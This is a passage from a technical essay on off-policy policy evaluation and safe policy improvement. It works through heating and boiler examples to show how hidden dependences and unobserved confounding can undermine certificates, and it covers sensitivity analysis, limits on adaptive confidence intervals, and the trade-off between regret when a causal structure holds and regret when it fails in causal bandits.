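Suppose a boiler never overheats while its relief valve is open, but overheats in half of all steps when the valve is closed. The baseline always keeps the valve open. Because the valve never moves in the log, it carries no information about overheating, and a structure learner has no basis for making it a parent. The resulting model is exactly right about every logged step, so more data from the same baseline would not reveal the error. If a new policy closes the valve to save heat, the model's L1 error is 1. If overheating destroys the boiler, the exact bound at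 a discount factor of 0.9 allows a loss of 82 percent of the highest possible value.

In a simpler example from Zhu and colleagues, a model that predicts sunrise from a rooster's crowing makes no errors on the data, but a planner that treats the crowing as the cause will force the rooster to crow to get a sunny day.

Because the log contains no example of closing the valve, both flat SPIBB and the structure-learning version described in the theorem would keep it open. But Simão and Spaan's experiments use a modified pairwise test that skips configurations that never occur in the log, so the test could accept a parent set without the valve.

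A parent that varies only rarely causes a milder form of the same problem. The linear bound also holds if η is the model's average error over the state-action pairs that the new policy visits, with later visits discounted. A log gives the average error over the baseline's visits. If the new policy visits some pairs up to C times as often as the baseline, the average error over its visits can be up to C times as large. Suppose the baseline closes the valve in one step in a thousand. The model's average error over the log is then 0.001, which at a discount factor of 0.9 would allow an error of only 0.45 percent in the value. The average error is 1 for a policy that always keeps the valve closed.

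A log's coverage is the extent to which it includes what the new policy will do. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* that guarantees for evaluating a new policy from logged data typically depend on a number that measures coverage. Hallak and colleagues require coverage only of the parents' configurations, which is easier to achieve than coverage of whole states. Their measure can be infinite if the baseline never visits a configuration that the new policy visits. But an analyst can compute it only for the parents in the graph, which do not include the valve in the boiler example.

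### When a hidden dependence does no harm

A model with a large L1 error can still give the correct value. In the heat-leak example, heating room 2 works with probability 0.9 when room 3 is warm and 0.5 when it is cold, and a model that omits room 3 predicts 0.82. Suppose room 3's temperature varies independently from step to step and the reward depends only on room 2. The table compares three policies.

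| New policy | Room 3 is warm when room 2 is heated | Model's prediction | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores room 3 and leaves it as it was | 80% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Saves energy by letting room 3 cool down | 20% | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Heats room 2 only when room 3 is cold | 0% | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Under the first policy, the model is wrong in every state but right on average, and the value depends only on the average. The environment with hidden coins was harmless for the same reason, as long as the policy reacted only to coarse differences in temperature. The second policy's actions don't depend on room 3, but they change how often room 3 is warm, which changes the average.

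The effect of a structural error also depends on the reward. A factored model treats the two machines as independent, although their shared power supply fails in one step out of ten. If the reward is the number of machines running, the model correctly predicts an average of 1.8. If the reward is 1 whenever at least one machine is running, the model predicts an average of 0.99, but the true value is 0.90. A policy that relies on the second machine as a spare would rest on the same error.

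A hidden dependence is therefore harmless if neither the new policy nor the reward depends on the variables that carry it, and the policy does not change how those variables behave. An operator can enforce part of this by restricting the policy class. If the new policy cannot use measurements from room 3 or change how it is heated, the model no longer has to be right about how room 3 affects room 2. However, the operator gives up any improvement that depends on room 3.

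Keeping the new policy close to the baseline also helps, but less so over long sequences. If each action's probability can rise by at most 5 percent of its old value, a sequence of 20 actions can become at most 2.7 times as likely, and a sequence of 100 actions at most 131 times as likely.

None of this helps if the baseline responded to the hidden variable, as the experienced operator did in the valve example, because the averages in the log then reflect the baseline's choices.

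### Assuming a limit on the confounding

If the log omits something the baseline reacted to, an analyst can run a sensitivity analysis, which means assuming a limit on that factor's influence and computing the worst case within the limit. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) defines the limit in terms of odds, where the odds of heating are the probability of heating divided by the probability of not heating. Between two situations that look the same in the log, the odds may differ by a factor of at most Γ, and Γ = 1 means there is no confounding. In the earlier heating log, the unrecorded weather moved the probability of heating from 0.1 to 0.9, so the odds moved from 1/9 to 9 and Γ was 81.

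Sensitivity analysis shows how fragile the false certificate from that log was. The certificate put never heating at 0.50 per step and the baseline at 0.45. In half of the steps the baseline did not heat, so the two policies acted identically and these steps can't favour either one. In the other half the baseline heated, and the room became warm 50 percent of the time, so the baseline averaged 0.4 per step after subtracting 0.1 for heating. Never heating is better only if the room would have become warm without heating in more than 40 percent of these steps.

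The log does not show this share, q. It shows only that half the rooms became warm in the steps without heating, which are odds of 1. If the hidden factor changes the odds of heating by at most Γ, then the odds of a room becoming warm on its own can also differ by at most Γ between the heated and unheated steps. So q/(1 − q) is at least 1/Γ, q is at least 1/(1 + Γ), and the value of never heating is at least

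0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5/(1 + Γ).

| Γ | Lowest possible q | Worst-case value of never heating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 44% | 0.47 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.42 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.30 |
| 81 | 1.2% | 0.26 |

The certificate holds up to Γ = 1.5, where the worst case equals the baseline's 0.45. Namkoong and colleagues call this breakdown point the design sensitivity. In the worst case at that point, the baseline heats 44 percent of the time when the room would become warm on its own and 55 percent of the time when it would not. Almost any controller with a sensor missing from the log would show a larger gap between these two rates.

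A certificate can absorb more confounding when the effect is stronger. If the room became warm after 70 percent of the heated steps and 40 percent of the unheated ones, and heating cost nothing, the breakdown point for a policy that always heats would be the ratio of the two odds, (0.7/0.3)/(0.4/0.6) = 3.5. With 1,000 steps, half of them heated, the analyst can allow for sampling error by replacing the two percentages with cautious limits of 66 and 44 percent, which lowers the breakdown point to about 2.4.

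The breakdown point also depends on how well the analyst computes the worst case. A cruder method divides the importance-weighted return by Γ, which lowers the breakdown point for never heating from 1.5 to 1.1. Namkoong and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation of whether to give sepsis patients antibiotics on arrival, using data generated with Γ = 5. Their own method supported the right choice up to Γ = 5.6 and the cruder one only up to 1.75, so only their method would have justified the choice. For single decisions, *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives a formula for the worst case and then searches for the policy with the best worst-case value.

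A certificate requires only the difference between two policies' values, which the analyst may know much more precisely than either value. *Candidate-Set Sensitivity of Proximal Pessimistic Policy Selection* (Sayah Varg, Ostadmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one policy is worth 2 + u and another u, where u is an unknown number between −10 and 10. Their ranges of possible values overlap almost completely, but the first policy is always better by 2.

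Ranking policies by their separate worst cases can therefore select the wrong policy. Sayah Varg and colleagues tested a heuristic version of this rule in a simulated environment with confounded data. As the log grew from 2,000 to 128,000 episodes, the average shortfall from the best candidate rose from 0.095 to 0.180. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate reduced the shortfall to zero but did less well in other environments.

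### Confounding at every step

With several decisions in a row, even weak confounding can badly bias an estimate. In an example by Namkoong and colleagues, a hidden coin determines the outcome and the actions have no effect. On heads, the outcome is good and the baseline tends to choose action 1. On tails, the outcome is bad and the baseline tends to choose action 0. With Γ = 1.5, the baseline chooses the favored action only 55 percent of the time. But episodes in which it chose action 1 ten times in a row are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as likely with heads as with tails. Importance sampling would therefore estimate that always choosing action 1 succeeds 88 percent of the time, when the true figure is 50 percent. With 20 steps the estimate would be 98 percent, and logging more episodes would not correct it.

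*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that bounds for confounding at every step become uninformative near Γ = 1.5, but bounds for a single confounded decision can certify a comparison beyond Γ = 5. Namkoong and colleagues therefore recommend their method for cases where hidden information affects one known decision. In the sepsis example, a doctor might react to something unrecorded when the patient arrives, after which the staff follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. A heating controller with an unlogged weather sensor, by contrast, reacts to hidden information at every step.

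*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) deals with policies that run indefinitely. It builds on methods that weight states by how often each policy visits them, which avoids multiplying ratios over whole sequences. Analyses of this kind can assume that a hidden factor's value at one step is independent of its value at the next. This might hold for brief sensor faults, but not for cold weather, which usually lasts for days.

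Γ concerns only how the baseline chose its actions. If the controller draws its actions from logged probabilities, Γ is 1, but sunlight can still create a false arrow between two rooms. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) instead limits a hidden factor's effect on the transitions, allowing it to multiply or divide the odds of each next state by at most Δ. The method then searches for the policy with the best worst-case value within that limit.

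For a variable with two equally likely values, an L1 error of 0.01 corresponds to a Δ of only 1.02. With Δ = 1.5, the L1 error can reach 0.2. At a discount factor of 0.9, the error in value can then be as large as 47 percent of the highest possible value, by the exact form of the simulation lemma. If sunlight fully determines whether a room becomes warm, no finite Δ is large enough.

### Why the log cannot supply Γ

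Suppose a controller tosses a fair coin to decide whether to heat a room that becomes warm half the time, heated or not. Its log would look exactly like the one in the heating example, so no statistic computed from the log can distinguish this building from the one with the unrecorded weather. In this building Γ is 1 and never heating is worth 0.50, whereas in the one with the unrecorded weather Γ is 81 and never heating is worth 0.30.

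An analyst generally cannot avoid choosing Γ by constructing an interval that is valid for any amount of confounding but becomes narrow when there is none. Ma, Verchand and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data*. In their model, a share of the treatment decisions may depend on the hidden outcomes in any way, and the rest are random. If the analyst knows only a limit on the variance, every interval that is valid for all such shares keeps at least a fixed length as the data grow, even if the true share is zero.

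Ma and colleagues show that assuming a normal distribution lets a point estimate converge to the true effect, but no valid interval can shrink with it unless the analyst also knows the variance. Even then, halving the interval's length requires raising the sample size to roughly the fourth power. They applied the known-variance method to the birth weights of 4,642 children. The estimated difference between the children of non-smokers and smokers was 284 grams, with an interval from −641 to 1,209 grams.

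The share of confounded decisions is often easier to judge than a ratio of odds. In the heating example, suppose the controller normally tosses a fair coin but a caretaker sometimes overrides it for unrecorded reasons. The certificate for never heating then holds as long as the caretaker makes at most one decision in nine. The operator may be able to estimate the caretaker's share by checking work schedules or asking the caretaker.

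Other ways of setting the limit also need outside information. Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the people who made the decisions. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) leaves the choice to policymakers' prior beliefs, or calibrates it with an instrument, a variable that affects the action and affects the outcome only through the action. An electricity tariff that influences when the controller heats might serve as one. The analyst uses the instrument to compute a separate lower bound, then picks the smallest limit on confounding for which the sensitivity analysis is at least as cautious. This replaces a guess about Γ with the assumption that the tariff affects the rooms only through the heating.

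A single limit can also fit some cases badly. If the controller always heats in cold weather, the odds of heating are infinite there, and no finite Γ holds. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) therefore allows a share of cases to have action probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises users to trust an estimate if its sensitivity analysis gives a narrow range, and to collect more data that resolve the confounding if the range is wide. A narrow range is reassuring only if the assumed limit, Γ, is right, and the additional data have to be collected differently. Another 10,000 steps from the same controller would leave Γ just as uncertain, whereas a few weeks of heating at random with logged probabilities would remove the confounding of the heater. A trial could also vary things that the baseline never varied,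 such as the boiler's relief valve, but that would mean taking the risk that the certificate was supposed to rule out in advance.

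## Whether one guarantee can be tight when the structure holds and valid when it fails

Suppose the operator does heat at random for 400 steps, with the heater on for half of them. This trial gives an unbiased estimate of how much heating raises the probability of a warm room, with a standard error of about 0.05. An ordinary log of 40,000 steps gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.005, but that estimate is right only if the learned graph is correct in showing that nothing unrecorded links the heater to the temperature. In general, no single lower bound on the effect can be nearly as tight as the log's when the graph is right and still hold with 95 percent probability when the graph is wrong.

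### Two buildings that look alike

Two hypothetical buildings have logs that look the same. In the first, the graph is right and heating raises the probability of a warm room by 0.05. In the second, the graph is wrong, heating has no effect, and a hidden influence adds 0.05 to the log's estimate. Only data from the trial can distinguish the buildings, but the two effects differ by just one standard error of the trial's estimate.

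Cai and Low (2004), in *An Adaptation Theory for Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, worked out what this costs. Let d be the gap between the two possible values, σ the noise in the measurement that distinguishes them, and α the permitted error probability. Any interval that is valid in both cases has an expected length of at least

d · (1 − α − Φ(d/σ − z)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is the value it exceeds with probability α. With α = 0.05, z is 1.645. For a noise of 1 and a gap of 1, the bound is 0.95 − Φ(−0.645), or about 0.69.

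The 0.69 comes from the best possible interval. In units of the trial's standard error, the true effect is 1 if the graph is right and 0 if it is wrong. The analyst reports only 1 if the trial's estimate is above 1.645, only 0 if it is below −0.645, and the whole range from 0 to 1 otherwise. If the graph is right, 26 percent of trials give the correct value of 1, 5 percent give the wrong value of 0, and the other 69 percent give the whole range. Someone who knew that the graph was right could have distinguished the two values using the log alone, where they are ten standard errors apart.

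The cost depends on the size of the gap:

| Gap, in standard errors of the trial | Minimum expected length, in the same units |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 1.4 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.11 |
| 3.3 | 0 |

A tiny error in the graph does little harm, and the trial would expose a large one. The costly errors lie in between.

If the hidden influence can have any size, the interval must allow for all these gaps at once. *Optimal inference in a class of regression models* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2015) gives a formula for the shortest possible expected length at a single favourable point. Here that length is 3.33 standard errors of the trial, compared with 3.92 for the usual interval from the trial alone. So the 40,000 logged steps can shorten the interval by at most 15 percent, even if the graph is right.

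### When adaptation is possible

Statisticians call a method adaptive if it is valid over a large class of possibilities and also does nearly as well on a smaller, favourable class as a method designed for that class. Cai and Low's general theorem uses a quantity called the between-class modulus of continuity. Take one possibility from the favourable class and one from the full class, no more than a distance ε apart, where the distance reflects how differently they would affect the data. The modulus ω(ε) is the largest amount by which the target quantity can differ between two such possibilities. With n observations, the expected length of a valid interval, in the worst favourable case, is at least

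(½ − α) · ω(z/√n).

For two overlapping convex classes, Cai and Low also construct intervals that come within a constant factor of this bound. Full adaptation is therefore possible when the modulus between the classes is of the same order as the modulus within the favourable class.

An interval that must stay valid when the structure fails is often much longer. Suppose an analyst estimates how much heat a room needs when it is 5 degrees outside. If the heat needed changes at most in proportion to the change in outdoor temperature, the interval's length can shrink like n^(−1/3), where n is the number of observations. If the interval must also cover rougher curves, where the heat needed can change in proportion to the square root of the temperature change, its length shrinks only like n^(−1/4), even when the true curve is smooth. Ignoring constants, a million observations would give a length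 of 0.032 instead of 0.01.

Knowing the direction of a relation can make a guarantee tight when the curve is smooth and keep it valid when it is not. The review *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation* (Cai, 2012) explains that adaptive intervals exist if the curve can only fall. For example, a room needs at least as much heat on days colder than 5 degrees as it does at 5 degrees, and at most as much on warmer days. The average heat needed on colder days and the average on warmer days therefore bracket the amount needed at 5 degrees, whether or not the curve is smooth, and the bracket is narrow when it is. *Adaptive Inference in Multivariate Nonparametric Regression Models Under Monotonicity* (2020) extends the approach to functions of several variables.

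In the worst case, not knowing which of two classes is right requires a wider interval than either class would alone. In the window example, one graph gives an effect of 0.2, another gives −0.3, and no data can distinguish them. Under either graph alone, the interval's length can shrink to zero. An interval valid under both must contain both values at least 90 percent of the time, so its expected length is at least 0.45.

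### What carries over to certificates

A certificate needs only a lower bound. A lower bound has no length, so Armstrong and Kolesár measure how far it falls below the true value. Only possibilities with a lower true value then matter, because a bound that is too low is still valid. In the trial example, no valid method can achieve a median shortfall below 1.645 × 0.05, or about 0.082. The trial alone achieves this minimum, so the log does not help. If heating raises the probability of a warm room by 0.05, a valid method can certify a positive effect in at most 26 percent of trials. An analyst who correctly trusted the log would certify a positive effect nearly every time.

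This changes if the operator knows the direction of the error. In the earlier heating log, the controller heated mainly in cold weather, so heating seemed to have no effect when its true effect was 0.4. If hidden influences can only make heating look less effective than it is, the log's lower bound on the effect is valid however large they are, and tight when there are none. The bound helps certify a policy that heats more, but the same bias makes a policy that heats less look safer than it is, as it did in the false certificate for never heating.

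Without such asymmetry there is little to gain. Armstrong and Kolesár prove that if the class of possibilities is convex and symmetric, so that every deviation could equally well have the opposite sign, the standard worst-case bound is at least 50 percent efficient even at the most favourable point. In a typical smoothness problem it is about 95 percent efficient. They conclude that an analyst must state in advance how smooth the curve is, because methods that estimate this from the data either gain little or lose their validity.

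Cai and Low proved their theorem for Gaussian models with a known noise level. Armstrong and Kolesár extend theirs to unknown error distributions in large samples. A controller's log has yes-or-no outcomes and steps that depend on one another, so it fits neither setting exactly. A cruder argument works for any log. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities of the same log event in two environments. If a method issues a certificate with probability at most δ in the environment where it is false, it issues that certificate with probability at most δ + D in the other, where it is correct.

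In the ten-step morning warm-up, the candidate policy heats only in the last two steps. In the first case, comfort depends only on those two steps, and the candidate achieves it 60 percent of the time. The second case is the same except that, after exactly the candidate's sequence of ten actions, the probability of comfort is just under the threshold of 0.48. A logged episode follows that sequence with probability 1/1,024, so for 2,400 episodes D is at most 2,400 × 0.12/1,024, or about 0.28. A method that is valid in both cases can certify the candidate in at most 33 percent of logs, while the estimate that assumes the structure would certify it in about 75 percent.

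### Testing the structure before using it

An analyst might first check whether the trial and the log agree, and rely on the log if they do. If heating has no effect but a hidden influence adds 0.05 to the log's estimate, a standard 5 percent test would find no conflict in about 83 percent of trials. In those cases the analyst would report a lower bound of about 0.04 for an effect that is zero, so the real error probability is at least 83 percent rather than the stated 5 percent.

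A point estimate can adapt to an unknown bias in settings where an interval cannot. *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (Chen, Zhang and Ye, 2021) studies how to combine a medical trial with a larger set of patient records that may be biased. If the two sources differ by no more than a few standard errors, the paper's estimator treats the records as unbiased. Otherwise it corrects them by the amount beyond that margin. It then averages the two sources, with most of the weight on the larger one. Apart from logarithmic factors, its error is as small as that of an analyst who knows in advance how large the bias could be and chooses between pooling the sources and using only the trial.

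But the analyst doesn't learn how accurate the estimate is in the particular case. Chen and colleagues prove that a valid interval can be much shorter than the trial's own only if the analyst already has a limit on the bias well below the trial's standard error. If that limit were 0.01, for example, the operator could subtract 0.01 for bias and 0.008 for noise from the log's estimate, which gives a bound 0.018 below it instead of 0.082. The limit has to come from outside the data, as the limit on confounding does in a sensitivity analysis.

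Hoffmann and Nickl (2011) show in *On Adaptive Inference and Confidence Bands* that valid adaptive bands for a whole probability density exist exactly when a test can tell the favourable class from everything else the band must cover. To make such a test possible, the analyst has to exclude densities that lie just outside the favourable class. In the trial example, the analyst would assume that the hidden influence is either zero or at least about 3.3 standard errors (0.165).

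Hoffmann and Nickl argue that the excluded cases are rare, because natural prior distributions give them a vanishing probability. This resembles the defence of faithfulness, and the same objection applies. The effect of a missing arrow can be any size, so it would be strange to allow a bias of 0.165 but rule out one of 0.05. If the analyst excludes nothing, an adaptive band can still be valid for each fixed density as the sample grows. But like a test with only pointwise level, it gives no error probability for the operator's log.

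### Algorithms that learn while they act

Some learners choose their own actions and can correct mistakes later. Suppose a building has 100 heating programmes, and each morning a controller runs one of them and receives a comfort score between 0 and 1. This is a bandit problem, in which each choice brings an immediate reward and doesn't affect later rounds. The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected reward lost compared with running the best programme every day.

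The standard algorithm, UCB (for upper confidence bound), keeps an average score for each programme and adds a bonus that shrinks the more the programme is tried. It always runs the programme with the highest total, so it keeps testing programmes with few trials. With A programmes, its regret after T rounds is of order √(AT), up to logarithmic factors. For 100 programmes and a million rounds, √(AT) is 10,000.

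Now suppose the controller also records which of four temperature bands the room is in at opening time. If comfort depends on the programme only through this band, every programme provides evidence about the same four average scores. C-UCB, a causal version of UCB, estimates each band's average from all the programmes together. To score a programme, it weights these averages, with their bonuses, by the probability that the programme leads to each band. With Z bands, the regret falls to order √(ZT), which is 2,000 in this example.

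Bilodeau, Wang and Roy (2022), in *Adaptively Exploiting d-Separators with Causal Bandits*, call an environment conditionally benign if the reward has the same distribution for every action once the recorded variable is known. They prove that when this condition fails, C-UCB's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, so its average loss per round may never approach zero.

An example with two programmes and two bands shows how this happens. Programme A is noisy and programme B is quiet, and people mind the noise at every temperature.

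| | Share of warm mornings | Score when warm | Score when cold | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 90% | 0.55 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Programme B | 10% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

Programme B is better. But however often C-UCB runs each programme, the pooled score is at least 0.55 for warm mornings and at most 0.5 for cold ones. C-UCB therefore settles on programme A, which produces warm mornings more often. It loses 0.055 per round, or about 55,000 over a million rounds. Programme A also produces plenty of cold mornings, so a shortage of data on them does not push C-UCB back to programme B.

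### Switching when the test fails

Bilodeau and colleagues designed HAC-UCB to detect this. It first runs every programme for a while and checks the band probabilities it was given. It then follows C-UCB, but in every round it also compares two estimates for each programme, one from that programme's own scores and one from the pooled averages. If they differ by more than sampling error and a fixed tolerance allow, HAC-UCB switches permanently to ordinary UCB.

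HAC-UCB keeps the regret of order √(ZT) if the structure holds, and its regret is at most of order √(AZ) · T^(3/4) if it doesn't. This bound grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round goes to zero. In simulations without the structure, HAC-UCB switched and overtook C-UCB, but did worse than UCB.

These guarantees need very long runs. For 100 programmes and four bands, √(AZ) · T^(3/4) is about 632,000 after a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The test's tolerance is √(AZ · ln T)/T^(1/4), or about 2.3, but scores lie between 0 and 1, so the test could never detect a failure in this example. The tolerance falls to 0.1 only after about a trillion rounds.

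### The price of not knowing

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can have regret of order √(AT) in every environment and still do better than that whenever the structure holds. They left open what the best compromise is. Liu, Attias and Roy (2024), in *Causal Bandits*, found it. If R₁ is an algorithm's largest regret in environments with the structure and R₂ its largest regret in any environment, then

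R₁ · R₂ must be at least of order A · T,

unless R₂ grows in proportion to T. With 100 actions and a million rounds, the product must be at least 100 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the possible compromises include:

| Regret if the structure holds | Smallest possible worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 4,000 | 25,000 |
| 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 |

The last row is UCB, which ignores the structure. Any algorithm that gets the full benefit of the structure, reducing regret from 10,000 to 2,000, can have regret as high as 50,000 when the structure fails.

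A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the structure holds and 99 programmes are each 0.05 worse than the best one. An algorithm with a regret of 2,000 can run inferior programmes only 40,000 times, or about 400 times each. Now suppose one of them is actually 0.05 better than the supposed best, for a reason unrelated to the temperature band. Detecting a difference of this size in noisy scores takes roughly 1/0.05², or 400, trials. The algorithm may therefore miss it and lose 0.05 in each of a million rounds, or 50,000 in total. It kept its regret low by rarely trying the programmes that the structure ruled out, but only those trials could have shown that the structure was wrong.

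Liu and colleagues reach every compromise in the table, up to logarithmic factors, with a method called dynamic balancing. It runs C-UCB and UCB side by side, each with a stated limit on how much regret it should accumulate. In each round, the algorithm with the smaller scaled limit so far chooses the programme. If an algorithm's average reward is too low to be consistent with its limit, dynamic balancing suspends it but can bring it back later. In HAC-UCB, by contrast, C-UCB makes all the choices until the switch, so its mistakes can build up. Dynamic balancing checks only whether relying on the structure earns the reward it should, without testing any independence.

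Learners can do better than this frontier allows if they assume more about how the structure might fail. Zhao and Zhou (2025), in *Causal Bandit Over Unknown Graphs*, combine passive and experimental data without knowing the graph, and their method's regret depends much less on the number of actions than the regret of standard methods does. Their main setting assumes normal distributions and no hidden causes, though they also extend the method to hidden causes. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) lists other methods for unknown graphs that assume linear equations or additive effects. A reward that changes for only one programme, as in the calculation above, may violate such assumptions.

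### Knowing what the actions do

C-UCB needs to know how likely each programme is to lead to each temperature band. Liu and colleagues prove that without any such knowledge, an algorithm's worst-case regret is of order √(AT) even if the structure holds, so the structure brings no benefit. Approximate knowledge with an L1 error of order √(1/T), or 0.001 in the example, preserves the benefit for the algorithm they study. An error of order √(A/T), or 0.01, can eliminate it for any algorithm.

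The controller can't easily learn these probabilities during the run. Estimating the probabilities of four equally likely bands to within an L1 error of 0.01 takes about 19,000 rounds for one programme. For 100 programmes this is 1.9 million rounds, more than the whole run. An older log could supply the probabilities, but only for programmes the baseline ran often and only if nothing unrecorded influenced its choice. So a learner that correctly assumes comfort depends only on the temperature band still needs good data on how each programme affects the band.

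### Using structure without relying on it

A certificate has to limit the risk before the new policy runs, and low regret does not guarantee this. Regret adds up losses over a whole run, so an algorithm can have low regret even if it tries harmful actions early on and drops them later. UCB, for example, runs every programme at least once. Always keeping the baseline satisfies any certificate, but its regret grows in proportion to T if a better action exists. The regret figures therefore do not translate into error probabilities, although bounds on both rely on pairs of environments that the learner cannot tell apart.

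To get a certificate, a learner can use the structure to choose a policy and other data to decide whether to accept it, as in the split-and-test method. In the heating example, the learner might use the graph to choose a policy of heating more, then test that policy in a randomised trial. The trial would need about 2,500 steps instead of 400 to have an 80 percent chance of certifying a true effect of 0.05, though a doubly robust correction could lower that number.

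If mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, the operator can, as in dynamic balancing, adopt the policy that the structure recommends and monitor its rewards. Suppose the baseline keeps a room warm about half the time and the new policy keeps it warm 5 percentage points less often. A standard test would detect this with 80 percent probability after about 620 steps, by which time the room would have lost about 31 warm steps. That may be acceptable for a heating schedule, but not for the boiler with the closed relief valve, where the first sign of a mistake could be the loss of the boiler.
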